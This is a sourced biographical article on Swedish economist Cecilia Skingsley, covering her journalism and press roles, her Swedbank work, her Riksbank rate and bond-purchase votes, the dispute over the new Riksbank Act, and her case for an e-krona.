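# Cecilia Skingsley: career from Swedish bank economist to head of the BIS Innovation Hub

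## Education and work before the Riksbank, to 2013

Cecilia Skingsley (born 1968 in Stockholm) is a Swedish economist and former journalist. Since June 2025 she has been County Governor of Stockholm, heading the national government's administrative board in the county. She previously ran the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, after nine years on the board that sets Sweden's policy interest rate.

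Her career runs as follows, with most of the dates to 2013 from the Riksbank's *CV Cecilia Skingsley* (2013) and most of the later ones from the BIS's *Cecilia Skingsley*, a biographical page, and Agustín Carstens's *Statement on the appointment of Cecilia Skingsley as County Governor of Stockholm* (2025):

- 1989–1991: news reporter at SAF Radio City, a commercial radio station in Stockholm
- 1991–1994: press secretary at the Ministry of Finance
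- 1994–1995: press secretary to Carl Bildt, leader of the Moderate party
- 1995–1998: reporter at *Dagens industri*, a daily business newspaper
- 1998–2000: macro analyst at ABN Amro Bank, Stockholm
- 2000–2007: *Dagens industri* again, as reporter, columnist and financial markets editor
- 2007–2013: head of currency and fixed-income research at Swedbank
- February–May 2013: chief economist at Swedbank
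- May 2013–August 2022: member of the Riksbank's Executive Board, from November 2019 as first deputy governor
- September 2022–June 2025: head of the BIS Innovation Hub
- since June 2025: County Governor of Stockholm

A central bank is the public authority that issues a country's money and looks after its value. Skingsley said on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast (2023), a programme about financial regulation, that legislators ask central banks to keep both money and the financial system stable. To do that, she said, they have to supply good money that holds its value reasonably well and works efficiently for payments. Central banks usually protect money's value by setting the interest rates on commercial banks' very short-term deposits and loans with them. The rates that households and companies face tend to follow. Higher rates slow spending and, after a while, inflation, while lower rates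 do the reverse.

Sveriges Riksbank (the Riksbank) is Sweden's central bank. It issues the krona and sets the policy rate, which it uses to steer other interest rates. In Skingsley's time, a six-member Executive Board ran the bank and voted on the rate, and a separate body, the General Council, chose the board's members. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, is a bank for central banks, which own it and also use it as a forum. Since 2019 it has had the Innovation Hub, where staff build and test financial technology with central banks.

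### Training

Skingsley's first degree is a Bachelor of Arts in economics and political science from Stockholm University. An OECD (2020) conference biography calls it a BSc in economics, but the Riksbank's CV is the better authority. She also has a Certified European Financial Analyst (CEFA) diploma from the Stockholm School of Economics' executive education arm, formerly known as IFL, and studied journalism at the Poppius school in Stockholm. The Swedish version of the Riksbank's *CV Cecilia Skingsley* (2013) describes the journalism course as training for daily newspapers.

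A bachelor's degree in economics teaches enough theory to follow an argument about inflation or unemployment and notice its flaws. The analyst diploma is vocational training for people who price bonds and value companies. Journalism school teaches students to find things out and explain them clearly by a deadline.

Skingsley's education prepared her to use forecasts, to judge what they meant for a bond price or a state budget, and to explain them to people who would never read them. It did not train her in research, as a doctorate would have. A doctorate in economics usually takes four years or more and ends in original work, such as a new model or a statistical estimate of cause and effect, which other economists then examine. Someone with that background can analyse the workings of a central bank's forecasting model. Both kinds of member are useful on a rate-setting board, though one without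 a doctorate presumably relies more on the staff for modelling.

### The Ministry of Finance in the banking crisis

In 1991, at about 23, she left radio to become press secretary and personal spokesman for Bo Lundgren, the cabinet minister for fiscal and financial affairs. Urban Bäckström, then state secretary at the same ministry, recalled in *What Lessons Can Be Learned from Recent Financial Crises?* that he had been in the job only a few days when he learned from a phone call at the beginning of October 1991 how bad things were. *Lessons Learned*, Haggerty's (2024) summary of an interview with Lundgren for Yale, describes him as one of the main figures in managing the financial crisis that followed.

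Stefan Ingves, who headed the ministry's financial markets department and was later governor of the Riksbank, described the causes of the crisis in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2022). Sweden had kept ceilings on lending, caps on interest rates and controls on foreign exchange for longer than most rich countries, and began removing them in the mid-1980s. Officials expected credit to rise to a higher level and stay there, but it kept growing, and the bankers making the loans had little experience of risk. The exchange rate was fixed, so the Riksbank could not use interest rates in the normal way to slow the boom. When the loans, many of them on commercial property, went bad, Sweden had a currency crisis and a budget crisis at the same time.

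Sweden's seven largest banks had loan losses equal to 12 per cent of annual GDP, according to Credit Writedowns' *The Swedish banking crisis response*, and five of them needed new capital from the state or their owners. The country had no deposit insurance. According to VoxEU, the government, together with the Social Democratic opposition, announced in a press release on 24 September 1992 that it would fully protect the banks' depositors and other creditors.

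Ingves says that the guarantee was never legally binding and that the ministry intended this, which matters for understanding what a press secretary did there. The government declared that it would make the banks whole but did not say how. Creditors could not use the promise to claim money from the National Debt Office. If Ingves is right, the measure that headed off a run on the banks was at first a public statement, which worked because people believed it.

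Skingsley described her part briefly on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast, saying that she had been in charge of all the communications the government had to produce on why the crisis had happened and what to do about it. (The transcript has her claiming to have been "the Minister of Finance", evidently a transcription error for having worked at the ministry.) "All" seems an overstatement, since she was the spokesman for one minister, and the prime minister and the Riksbank also spoke publicly about the crisis. But Lundgren was responsible for the banks, so his office would have done most of the work of explaining their rescue.

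It is harder to say how much difference the explaining made. Asked whether it had been a struggle to get taxpayers to accept the guarantee, Ingves said no, because matters were already past the point of no return. VoxEU gives much of the credit to the agreement between government and opposition, which made voters trust the policy. Support from both big parties would also have made a press secretary's job easier.

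Skingsley later discussed crisis communication in two interviews. *The Power of Communication During a Financial Crisis* (2019) is a podcast that the Toronto Centre, which trains financial supervisors, recorded with her at a crisis preparedness course in Stockholm when she was deputy governor. She talked about why communication matters in a crisis, drew lessons from the Swedish crisis of the early 1990s and touched on social media as a tool for supervisors. Haggerty (2025) interviewed her for Yale's *Lessons Learned* about a longer period, from her time at the ministry through Swedbank's troubles to the Covid-19 pandemic, and also asked about communications.

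### Between newspapers and trading rooms

In 1994 Skingsley became press secretary to Carl Bildt, who had been prime minister since 1991 and lost office that autumn. The Riksbank's Swedish CV lists her employer as the Moderates, the main centre-right party, which Bildt led. The English CV describes him as "former prime minister & chairman of the Moderate party", which leaves it unclear whom she worked for. Working for the party was more openly political than speaking for a minister about bank rescues.

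The BIS biography of Skingsley starts in 1998, with ABN Amro, so it omits both press posts, her radio work and her first years at *Dagens industri*. There is no sign that anyone was hiding the press posts. The Riksbank listed both in 2013, with the same years in each language, and she brings up the ministry herself in interviews. But someone who read only the BIS page would think she had worked only in finance and financial journalism, and would not learn that she had spent about four years speaking for politicians of one party. That work is relevant because she later held a post that is supposed to be independent of politicians.

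Skingsley became a news reporter at *Dagens industri* in 1995. She said on the Barefoot podcast that she became a journalist because she found it interesting to ask the questions and not only have to answer them. In 1998 she joined the people she had been writing about, as a macro analyst at the bank ABN Amro. Macro analysts at such banks follow growth, inflation and central banks, and tell traders and clients how the latest figures are likely to affect prices.

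Skingsley has described the trading rooms of the 1990s, when market makers, the dealers who stand ready to quote prices for buying and selling, were people. A central bank that wanted a rough picture of how easily a currency or bond was trading would phone a few of them. By 2023 computers did much of the market making, and she said there were not many people left to call.

In 2000 she returned to *Dagens industri* and stayed for seven years. Her English CV lists her as a financial journalist and head of the financial market section, while her Swedish CV lists her as finance editor, news reporter and columnist. This suggests that she ran the section, but probably not for all seven years. While working at Swedbank, she wrote columns for the business magazine *Affärsvärlden* (2007–08), the personal finance magazine *Privata Affärer* (2009) and the daily *Svenska Dagbladet* (2010–13).

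### Swedbank, 2007–2013

Swedbank grew out of Sweden's savings banks, some of which the state had to recapitalise three times in the early 1990s. By the end of 2012 it had 7.8 million retail customers and treated Sweden, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as its home markets.

Skingsley joined the bank in 2007 as head of research on currencies and fixed income (bonds and other debt that pays interest on set terms). Her Swedish title linked the job to the bank's trading side. Such research teams forecast exchange rates and interest rates for clients who trade on those forecasts, and much of the work is trying to predict what the central bank will do next.

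Swedbank still reported a strong profit for 2008, although its loan losses had grown fivefold from a very low level (Swedbank, 2009). For 2009 it reported a loss almost as large as that profit (Swedbank, 2010).

| Year | Result (SEK million) | Loan losses (SEK million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 11,996 | 619 |
| 2008 | 10,887 | 3,156 |
| 2009 | −10,511 | 24,641 |

In Swedbank's *Year-end report 2009* (2010), the chief executive attributed the loss to the financial crisis in the Baltic countries, Ukraine and Russia. Ingves was harsher, telling Yale that Swedish banks had become so exposed by expanding much too fast in the Baltic countries, and that nobody did anything when those countries asked Sweden for help.

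Besides the losses, funding was a problem. Banks continually borrow to replace debt that falls due, and in the autumn of 2008 lenders were refusing to lend. The Swedish state offered to guarantee a bank's new borrowing for a fee, so that a lender who doubted the bank could rely on the state. Unlike the promise of 1992, this guarantee came with signed agreements. Swedbank signed in November 2008, according to the National Debt Office, which ran the programme (Riksgälden, 2009).

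Swedbank used the guarantee heavily. In a 2010 filing, it put its total borrowing under the programme at SEK 421.2 billion, of which SEK 234.8 billion was for less than a year. Short loans are often renewed, so the total probably counts some of the debt more than once. The amount outstanding at the end of 2009, SEK 241 billion, is a better measure of Swedbank's dependence. Guarantees to all six participating institutions peaked at SEK 354 billion in June 2009, according to the Debt Office's *Swedish guarantee programme for banks concluded*. The dates differ, but Swedbank must have been by far the largest user.

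Swedbank had paid SEK 1.85 billion in fees by the end of 2009, and the Debt Office never had to pay out on a guarantee for any bank. The Local's *Swedbank pulls out of state bank rescue plan* (2010) reported that Swedbank stopped borrowing under the programme in July 2009, raised new capital from its shareholders in August and left in April 2010. The last of the loans already guaranteed ran until 2014.

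It would be wrong to blame Skingsley for the bank's losses or to credit her with its recovery. Her analysts wrote about currencies and interest rates, while other parts of a bank decide whom to lend to in Riga and how to raise money in a panic. Neither the Riksbank's CVs nor Swedbank's summary of her career gives her a role in those decisions. She was working at the bank when it came to depend on the state, and had earlier helped to explain such a rescue while working for the government.

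Skingsley became Swedbank's chief economist in 2013, according to the Riksbank. Two other sources could be read as saying that she held the post during the crash. The BIS gives a single pair of dates, 2007–13, for her two Swedbank posts, and Haggerty lists her in various roles, including chief economist, over the same years. Swedbank (2013) confirms the Riksbank's date. The bank named her on 11 February that year to replace Cecilia Hermansson, as part of a reorganisation that brought its economists, equity analysts and credit analysts into one unit under Angelique Angervall. Skingsley held the job for about three months.

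A bank's chief economist mostly speaks publicly for the bank on the economy. They are responsible for its forecasts for growth, inflation and interest rates, present them to customers and management, and comment on the latest figures for journalists. Michael Wolf, the chief executive, described the post in Swedbank (2013) as reaching out on issues that affect clients and supplying sound analysis of the economy. The chief economist does not normally have a say over lending. Skingsley's experience as a spokesman, editor and analyst clearly suited her to the job.

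Skingsley sat on the board of the Swedish Society of Financial Analysts from 2010 to 2012, and in 2012 she joined the board and investment committee of Swedbank Försäkring, the bank's insurance company. In April 2013, as chief economist, she called for the Riksbank to cut its policy rate. On 22 May she joined its Executive Board for a six-year term.

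## Interest-rate decisions at the Riksbank, 2013–2022

The General Council appointed Skingsley to the Executive Board in May 2013, together with Martin Flodén, an economics professor at Stockholm University. According to the Riksbank's *New deputy governors*, the council was unanimous about both. She was appointed for six years and he for five, and they replaced Lars E.O. Svensson and Barbro Wickman-Parak, whose terms had just ended. The notice credits her with experience of crisis management as head of analysis at Swedbank, though that job was running a research team.

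The council had questioned the candidates in private. According to The Local's *Riksbank unveils new board members*, Ulla Andersson of the Left Party, which had no seat on the council, compared the process to a papal election and wanted parliament to question candidates first.

The appointments raised expectations of a rate cut at the next meeting, Central Banking reported in *Riksbank deputy appointments boost easing hopes*. Svensson had left because he could not persuade his colleagues to ease more aggressively, and the two new deputies were possible supporters of that view. Skingsley had said in a Swedbank video that April that she found it "a bit difficult to understand" why the board had not lowered the rate.

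The policy rate was still 1.0 per cent, the level Skingsley had complained about, when she attended her first meeting on 2 July. Flodén and Karolina Ekholm wanted to cut it to 0.75 per cent, according to Currency Thoughts' *Swedish Riksbank Keeps 1.0% Repo Rate Level* (2013), but Skingsley voted with the other three to leave it unchanged. The board noted that the economy had moved much as it had forecast in April, according to the Riksbank's *Minutes of the monetary policy meeting held on 2 July* (2013). Because Skingsley had disagreed with the April decision, this was a weaker reason for her to hold the rate than for anyone who had agreed with it.

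### How the board voted

Each of the six members had one vote. If they split three against three, the governor's vote decided. A member could enter a reservation, a formal dissent published in the minutes with the member's name and reasons.

Board members did most of their arguing before the vote. In December 2016, for example, they had already discussed the forecasts at four meetings, and the staff had drafted a report that it expected a majority to support. Members could disagree without entering a reservation, so counting reservations understates how divided the board was.

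These are some of the main decisions of Skingsley's first five years:

| Meeting | Decision | Reservations |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | Hold the rate at 1.0% | Ekholm, Flodén |
| July 2014 | Cut from 0.75% to 0.25% | Ingves, af Jochnick |
| February 2015 | Cut below zero and start buying bonds | Flodén (bonds only) |
| July 2015 | Cut to −0.35% | Ohlsson |
| February 2016 | Cut to −0.50% | Flodén, Ohlsson |
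| December 2016 | Buy SEK 30 billion more in bonds | Flodén, Ohlsson, Skingsley |
| April 2017 | Buy SEK 15 billion more in bonds | Flodén, Ohlsson, Skingsley |
| December 2017 | Reinvest the money from maturing bonds | Flodén, Ohlsson |

### Cutting below zero, 2014–2016

In July 2014, Skingsley was one of four policymakers who outvoted the governor, Stefan Ingves, and the first deputy governor, Kerstin af Jochnick, to cut the repo rate by half a percentage point to 0.25 per cent. Economists had expected a cut to 0.50 per cent, according to AFP's *Swedish cuts rate to 0.25 per cent* (2014). Ingves and af Jochnick preferred that smaller cut because they thought it would return inflation to the 2 per cent target while taking some account of household debt, as they explained in the Riksbank's *Repo rate cut by half a percentage point to 0.25 per cent* (2014). The majority wanted a large cut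 to signal clearly that raising inflation now came first, according to the Riksbank's *Minutes of the monetary policy meeting held on 2 July 2014* (2014).

In February 2015 the board cut the rate below zero. At a negative rate, banks pay the central bank to hold their surplus money, which gives them a reason to lend it or put it elsewhere. The board also began to buy government bonds. The Riksbank (2015) reported only one reservation, Flodén's, against buying bonds at that point, so Skingsley backed both the cut and the purchases. She also backed another cut in July, when only Henry Ohlsson, another economics professor, wanted to leave the rate unchanged (Riksbank, 2015).

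Skingsley called the cut to −0.50 per cent in February 2016 the most difficult decision she had faced on the board, according to Central Banking's *Riksbank minutes reveal knife-edge decision to cut*. Sweden's economy was growing strongly, and the Riksbank had lowered its inflation forecast partly because of energy prices and rents, which had little to do with demand. But a longer spell of low inflation might make people stop believing in the target. According to the Riksbank's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Meeting held on 10 February*, several members argued that more easing by other central banks could also push up the krona and make imports cheaper. Skingsley voted for the cut, which passed by four votes to two.

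### The bond vote of December 2016

The Riksbank expected to have bought SEK 245 billion of government bonds by the end of 2016, according to InvestMacro's *Sweden holds rate, extends bond purchases to mid-2017*. At its meeting on 20 December, the board considered buying another SEK 30 billion over the next six months, split equally between ordinary and inflation-linked bonds. That would bring the total to SEK 275 billion, or 45 per cent of Sweden's government debt, according to Capital Economics' *Next Riksbank move will be to tighten monetary policy*.

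A central bank can buy bonds to lower longer-term interest rates, which its policy rate affects only indirectly. It pays with newly created deposits, and its purchases push up bond prices. Since a bond's payments are fixed, a higher price means a lower return. A bond that pays SEK 100 in a year returns about 1 per cent if it costs SEK 99, and about 0.5 per cent if it costs SEK 99.50.

The sellers then look for better returns elsewhere. Some buy mortgage bonds or shares, which makes it cheaper for Swedes to borrow and raise capital. Others sell kronor to buy foreign assets. This weakens the krona, which makes imports more expensive and Swedish exports easier to sell. All of this should raise inflation.

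The Riksbank's *Minutes of the monetary policy meeting held on 20 December 2016* (2016) record Skingsley's reasons for opposing further asset purchases. She thought low rates and earlier purchases had already raised demand enough to cause shortages. Companies were reporting a lack of labour on a scale last seen in 2007. She argued that weak demand therefore could not explain why inflation was still rising slowly, and that stimulating demand further was the wrong remedy.

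Skingsley also saw a possible drawback to the bond purchases. Investors had told the Riksbank in a survey that the bond market was working less well. She was not convinced, but she worried that investors who believed this might demand higher returns, the opposite of what the purchases were meant to achieve.

She largely agreed with the other side on the krona. She said that more purchases would reduce the risk of a sudden rise in the currency, but that the board already had a mandate to intervene in the foreign exchange market. In the English minutes she calls this mandate "an inhibitory factor", evidently meaning that it discouraged such a rise. She was ready to extend it in 2017.

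Skingsley did not present any of this as decisive. She said it was possible to support the proposal, the models could not easily settle the matter, and six people could reasonably differ about which risks to take.

The members in favour were more worried about inflation falling again. Per Jansson noted that it had been below the Riksbank's forecast four months in a row. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets policy for the euro area, had just extended its bond purchases through 2017. Af Jochnick argued that if the Riksbank stopped buying bonds while the ECB continued, the krona might strengthen and slow the rise in inflation. Ingves said that a small open economy had limited freedom to act independently, and that the krona still needed to stay closer to the euro than to the dollar.

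The vote on buying a further SEK 30 billion of government bonds was tied three to three, and Ingves's casting vote carried the proposal. The summary of the minutes refers to "a majority", which is correct only if his casting vote is counted as a second vote. Of the dissenters, Skingsley and Ohlsson wanted no further purchases, while Flodén wanted to buy SEK 15 billion of inflation-linked bonds, according to the Riksbank's *Further purchases of government bonds for SEK 30 billion*. Flodén feared that buying ordinary bonds would have less and less effect because the Riksbank already owned so many, as reported in Central Banking's *Riksbank dissenters raise range of concerns* (2017).

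The krona jumped after the announcement. InvestMacro suggested that the three reservations may have contributed, which would fit the majority's worry about the currency. But some investors had been hoping for a rate cut as well, so the jump is weak evidence about bond purchases.

In April 2017 the same three members opposed another SEK 15 billion of purchases, and Ingves's side won again. A new three-year wage agreement in industry had set smaller pay rises than the Riksbank expected, and it now thought inflation would take longer to settle at 2 per cent. Ingves argued that it would be easier to extend ongoing purchases than to restart them. According to the Riksbank's *Monetary policy minutes, April 2017* (2017), Skingsley saw no convincing argument for buying more now but said she might see one later. She also doubted that monetary policy had a simple answer if costs were staying low for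 structural reasons, and wanted the Riksbank to study how companies were adapting to digitisation, robotics and artificial intelligence.

### What the 2026 evaluation found

Parliament's Finance Committee later commissioned an outside review of the period from Morten Ravn, an economist at University College London, and Carolyn Wilkins, a former senior deputy governor of the Bank of Canada. Ravn and Wilkins (2026), in *Riksbank Evaluation, 2015–2024*, found that negative rates had worked at first but probably had less effect the lower they went. They called the evidence on bond purchases in 2015–2019 mixed, but economic modelling suggested that negative rates and bond purchases together had raised output and inflation, largely by weakening the krona.

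The last point supports the majority, because they were trying to protect the exchange rate. Ravn and Wilkins's findings on risk give more support to Skingsley. They concluded that the Riksbank did not have a good enough framework for weighing the dangers of its unusual measures, and did not always explain why the purchases went on so long in the later years of the decade.

When interest rates rose after 2021, the Riksbank's bonds lost so much value that the state had to put in new capital. Skingsley does not seem to have foreseen this. The drawback she stressed in December 2016 was damage to the bond market, and most of the losses presumably came from the much larger bond purchases made during the pandemic.

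This evidence does not settle whether the majority or the three dissenters were right. Ravn and Wilkins's findings on inflation concern the whole package of rate cuts and bond purchases, while the dissenters objected to the final SEK 45 billion of a SEK 290 billion programme. If the effect of all the purchases is hard to detect, the last sixth probably made little difference. But the majority also wanted to protect against a jump in the krona, and such protection can be worthwhile even if the jump never comes.

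### Was she a hawk?

The Dutch bank ING (2018) counted Skingsley among the board's three "hawkish members" because she had opposed both extensions of the bond purchases. Hawks tend to favour higher interest rates.

In *Riksbank Outsiders Back Hike, Insiders Cautious*, an article for the news service MNI, Robinson and Lakhani counted the serving board members' votes on interest rates. The article is undated, but it dates from autumn 2018, since they wrote it after an October meeting at which the board had signalled a rise in December or February. Skingsley had voted 34 times and never dissented. Ohlsson had dissented seven times, always for tighter policy, and Flodén six times, four of them for looser policy. At the October meeting, Ohlsson and Flodén wanted an immediate rise, and Skingsley did not.

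The count covers only interest rates, so it excludes her two reservations on bonds. It also excludes milder disagreement, such as in December 2016, when she said the Riksbank's forecast for its own rate was too low but entered no reservation on that point. Even so, she voted for every cut from July 2014 to February 2016, which a hawk would hardly have done. In November 2015 she gave a speech called "Low interest rates contributing to strong economic activity and rising inflation" (Riksbank, *Speeches by Cecilia Skingsley*).

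She also parted from the other two dissenters in December 2017. Central Bank News' *Sweden holds rate to reinvest maturing* (2017) reports that the board ended its net purchases at SEK 290 billion and decided to reinvest the money from maturing bonds, with around SEK 50 billion due in the first half of 2019. ING reported that Flodén and Ohlsson voted against the plan because they thought it would add to the stimulus. The Riksbank's holdings were going to keep growing in 2018. Skingsley supported reinvestment as the best way to improve conditions in the bond market, which had also been a reason not to buy more a year earlier.

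The best evidence for calling her a hawk on rates comes from 2019, when the policy rate was −0.25 per cent after a first rise in December 2018. That autumn, analysts at the bank Nordea expected Ingves, Ohlsson and Skingsley to form a majority for raising it again, according to MNI. The board raised the rate to zero in December, although growth had been slowing. The Riksbank's *Minutes of the monetary policy meeting held on 11 February 2020* (2020) describe an economy that had gone from stronger than normal to roughly normal. Nordea was only forecasting her vote, but if it was right, she was willing to end negative rates without waiting for another boom.

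### First deputy governor and the pandemic

Skingsley succeeded af Jochnick as first deputy governor in November 2019, during her second term. The first deputy governor stands in for the governor but has no extra vote on the policy rate. The post can bring other powers. For example, when the board prepared to intervene against a rising krona in January 2016, it left the details to the governor and first deputy governor together, according to a Riksbank statement published by MarketPulse.

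The pandemic reached Sweden a few months after her promotion. The board kept the rate at zero because it judged that a negative rate would do little while the pandemic was restricting supply. It concentrated on keeping credit available by lending to banks, arranging access to US dollars and again buying bonds, this time under a programme capped at SEK 700 billion, as RTTNews reported.

Ravn and Wilkins judged the first phase of the purchases, from March to June 2020, highly effective. They were more critical of what followed, when markets had calmed and the purchases turned into ordinary stimulus. Several board members, not named in Ravn and Wilkins's summary, had doubts about the cost and the risk to the Riksbank's balance sheet. Ravn and Wilkins also thought the Riksbank kept reinvesting for too long, well into 2022, when inflation was already high.

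In February 2022 the board split three against three over how fast to start tightening, and Ingves again cast the deciding vote, according to Reuters. He saw no reason to hurry. Figures published after the meeting showed that underlying inflation had jumped well above 2 per cent in January. In June the board raised the rate by half a point to 0.75 per cent. This was Skingsley's last decision before she left for Basel, according to MNI's *Law Will Encourage Riksbank Inaction-Skingsley*.

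### The dispute over the new Riksbank Act

In that interview, in July 2022, she criticised a new law on the Riksbank, due to take effect the following January, under which the bank would need approval from parliament's Finance Committee for measures to protect financial stability. Skingsley feared that this would create "an inaction bias", because a board member who expected an argument with politicians would find it easier to do nothing.

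The law had an exception for emergencies, but she thought using it would only postpone the argument. Politicians could ask afterwards whether the matter had really been urgent. If the economy recovered and inflation followed, they could blame the Riksbank for doing too much, and nobody would see the worse outcome it had prevented.

She also said it was hard to separate financial stability, where the Riksbank would need permission, from monetary policy, where it would not. The pandemic purchases, for example, began as a way to keep markets working and became a way to stimulate the economy, with no obvious point when their purpose changed.

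There is still a good case for the law, because purchases and emergency loans on this scale put public money at risk, and unelected officials decide on them. The state's capital injection after the bond losses later showed that risk more clearly than the arguments made in 2022 could. The bill also had strong support across the parties, so it was not one government's attempt to control interest rates.

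Experience since the Act took effect in 2023 has tested only part of Skingsley's warning that the bias would show up in "inflation troubles" as well as in crises. The Riksbank nevertheless kept raising the policy rate, eventually to 4 per cent, and Ravn and Wilkins called the tightening forceful. But the policy rate was the part of its work that the bank still fully controlled. Ravn and Wilkins evidently saw some merit in her warning about crises, because they recommended supporting swift action by the Riksbank in a crisis while respecting the new consultation rules.

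The Riksbank has become warier of buying bonds. Erik Thedéen, now the governor, told the Finance Committee in February 2026 that there should be a high threshold for asset purchases. In his slides, *Evaluation of monetary policy 2015–2024* (Thedéen, 2026), he also promised clearer reporting of costs and side effects. Thedéen attributed the caution to the experience of recent years, and losses that size would probably have made a central bank more careful under the old law too. Someone who shared Skingsley's fear might still see the inaction bias in it.

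## The e-krona and the decline of cash, 2016–2022

Swedes were giving up cash while Skingsley was voting on interest rates. The share of respondents to a Riksbank survey who had paid for their latest purchase in cash fell from 39 per cent in 2010 to 15 per cent in 2016, according to Ingves's slides *The e-krona and the payments of the future* (2018). In her speech *Should the Riksbank issue e-krona?* (2016), Skingsley said that the public's holdings of notes and coins had fallen from SEK 97 billion in 2007 to about SEK 61 billion in 2016, and that yearly withdrawals from cash machines had fallen from SEK 225 billion in 2010 to SEK 153 billion in 2015.

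No authority had planned the decline in cash. People preferred cards and Swish, a payment app that more than half of adults already had, and some bank branches stopped handling cash over the counter. In 2016, a large majority in the survey said they never or very rarely had trouble paying in cash. Complaints came more from small firms and local clubs that struggled to deposit their cash at a bank.

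### Two kinds of money

A banknote is central bank money, a claim on the Riksbank, which cannot normally go bankrupt, while the balance in an ordinary bank account is commercial bank money, a claim on a private bank that could fail. Central bank money also exists as electronic deposits, which banks and a few other institutions hold at the Riksbank and use to pay each other through the RIX system. The public cannot open accounts at the Riksbank, so if cash disappears, the only money available to households and most companies will be claims on private banks.

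The difference hardly matters to most people from day to day. The state guarantees deposits up to EUR 100,000 per person at each bank, and Swedes already relied almost entirely on commercial bank money. In 2016 they had about SEK 2,200 billion in deposits that they could withdraw on demand, against just over SEK 60 billion in cash.

### The speech of November 2016

In a speech at a financial technology conference in Stockholm on 16 November 2016, Skingsley asked whether the Riksbank should issue electronic money to the public, as it issues cash. She called this money an e-krona. It would be a retail central bank digital currency (CBDC), meaning one for the public rather than a wholesale CBDC for financial institutions.

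Skingsley said that printing had once made banknotes possible, and that private firms were now using phones and the internet to launch popular payment services. She saw no reason why the Riksbank should not use the same technology. If cash disappeared, she said, people would lose a means of payment that is anonymous, works without electricity or an internet connection, and can be handed over without a bank. People who cannot or do not want to use banks still need a way to pay. The market was deciding how much access the public had to central bank money, and she said she did not find this acceptable.

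Skingsley wanted the e-krona to complement notes and coins, which the Riksbank had a legal duty to issue. Some economists wanted a digital currency to replace cash so that central banks could push interest rates further below zero, since savers can escape a negative rate by holding banknotes. Skingsley did not base her case for the e-krona on monetary policy. The Riksbank's own rate was already negative, but she doubted that cash would hinder negative rates in Sweden.

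Skingsley also claimed that households and companies already needed central bank money, but she offered little evidence for this. By her own figures, they were choosing to hold less of it. People may still value a backup they seldom use, which is roughly what she argued about crises, but that is different from demand.

She left most of the design open. The Riksbank could keep e-kronor in accounts, so that a customer who lost a phone would not lose the money. Or it could issue digital units that people pass directly to each other, which would be closer to cash but easier to counterfeit and harder to reconcile with money-laundering rules. It could supply e-kronor through the banks, as it does with banknotes, or deal with the public itself and take on an enormous number of customers. She also did not settle whether e-kronor should pay interest, or whether the Riksbank should issue as many as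 people wanted.

Skingsley announced an investigation in which staff would list the questions about technology, policy and law and try to answer them before the Riksbank decided whether to build anything. IBTimes UK's *Sweden's central bank turns to national digital currency as society ditches cash* (2016) led with her line "We cannot wait any longer". In context she meant that the Riksbank had to take a position, though the line alone sounds like impatience to launch. When she reused the title for a talk in Chicago, *Should the Riksbank issue e-krona?* (2017), she noted on a slide that a launch was not certain and that more work would probably follow the two-year project.

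### What happens when a customer converts 1,000 kronor

Much of the dispute about the e-krona comes down to a few bookkeeping entries. Suppose a customer converts 1,000 kronor from a bank account into e-kronor, and the bank pays for them with money it holds at the Riksbank. These are the entries that change, in kronor:

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's asset: money at the Riksbank | 1,000 | 0 |
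| Bank's liability: customer's deposit | 1,000 | 0 |
| Riksbank's liability to the bank | 1,000 | 0 |
| Riksbank's liability to the customer (e-kronor) | 0 | 1,000 |

The customer is as rich as before. The Riksbank owes the same total, but to someone else. The bank's balance sheet has shrunk by 1,000 kronor, and the bank has lost a cheap source of funding.

Moving a deposit into e-krona would take money out of the banking system, as a cash withdrawal does. A transfer to another bank does not, because the second bank gains the deposit and the money at the Riksbank that the first one loses. Skingsley compared the banking system to communicating vessels, because money that leaves one bank turns up in another.

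If a customer moved 1,000 kronor from a bank deposit into e-kronor, a bank with no money to spare at the Riksbank would have to raise that amount. If it borrowed from the Riksbank, its balance sheet would stay the same size, but it would owe the central bank what it used to owe the customer. The Riksbank's balance sheet would grow by 1,000 kronor, with the loan on one side and the e-kronor on the other. The bank could also borrow from investors or offer savers a better rate, but both would usually cost more than the lost deposit, and borrowers might end up paying the difference. Selling assets quickly is difficult when most of them are mortgages.

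In a panic, millions of people might move their bank deposits into e-kronor on the same day. They could do so overnight on their phones, without the queues, empty cash machines and nuisance of storing banknotes that slow down a run into cash.

One common answer is to pay no interest on e-kronor, so that savers have little reason to hold many of them. That helps in normal times but less when the policy rate is negative, because a company whose bank charges it for large deposits would rather earn zero. It also helps less in a panic, when hardly anyone cares about interest.

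A limit on holdings is a stronger protection. With a hypothetical limit of 10,000 kronor for each of Sweden's 10 million people, at most SEK 100 billion would leave the banks, which is under 5 per cent of the on-demand deposits of 2016. But a limit also removes much of the benefit of safe money, because a saver with several million kronor above the deposit guarantee, who would lose the most if a bank failed, could move almost none of it.

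### Two years later

Skingsley returned to the e-krona on 22 November 2018 in *Considerations for a cashless future*. The Riksbank had found that existing technology could support an e-krona, though it would have to build one to learn more. It thought it could design one without excessive consequences for monetary policy or financial stability. It believed the law already allowed a simple version that stored value much as cash does, and it planned to ask parliament for clear authority to offer accounts.

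In 2016 she had mainly discussed what an e-krona might look like. Now she compared it with a payment market in which the state supplied no money to the public. Payment networks tend towards monopoly because they are expensive to build and cheap to extend to one more customer, and because everyone gains from using the same one. Visa and Mastercard already dominated card payments in Swedish shops, and much of the infrastructure was abroad. Cash had limited how far such companies could exploit their position. Skingsley argued that without cash the state would have to regulate the market in detail to get fair prices, security and access for everyone, which could be difficult and expensive.

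This is a good argument for public competition in payments but a weaker one for central bank money, because a state-owned service that moved ordinary bank deposits would also compete with Visa and Mastercard. Postgirot, one of her own precedents, was a payment system that the state started in the 1920s, and it did not give the public a new form of Riksbank money.

Her other argument does depend on central bank money. Economists often assume that people trust bank deposits because they can exchange them for central bank money. She asked, without claiming to know the answer, what would happen in a crisis if the public had lost confidence in all the banks and could no longer make that exchange.

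Skingsley said it was too early to decide whether she would support an e-krona for the public. If the Riksbank did issue one, she wanted private companies to distribute it, since they are better at dealing with customers. She thought the decision belonged to parliament, because payments are basic infrastructure. Parliament could also choose a fully private market, she said, but that "cannot be allowed to just happen."

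### The pilot, 2020–2023

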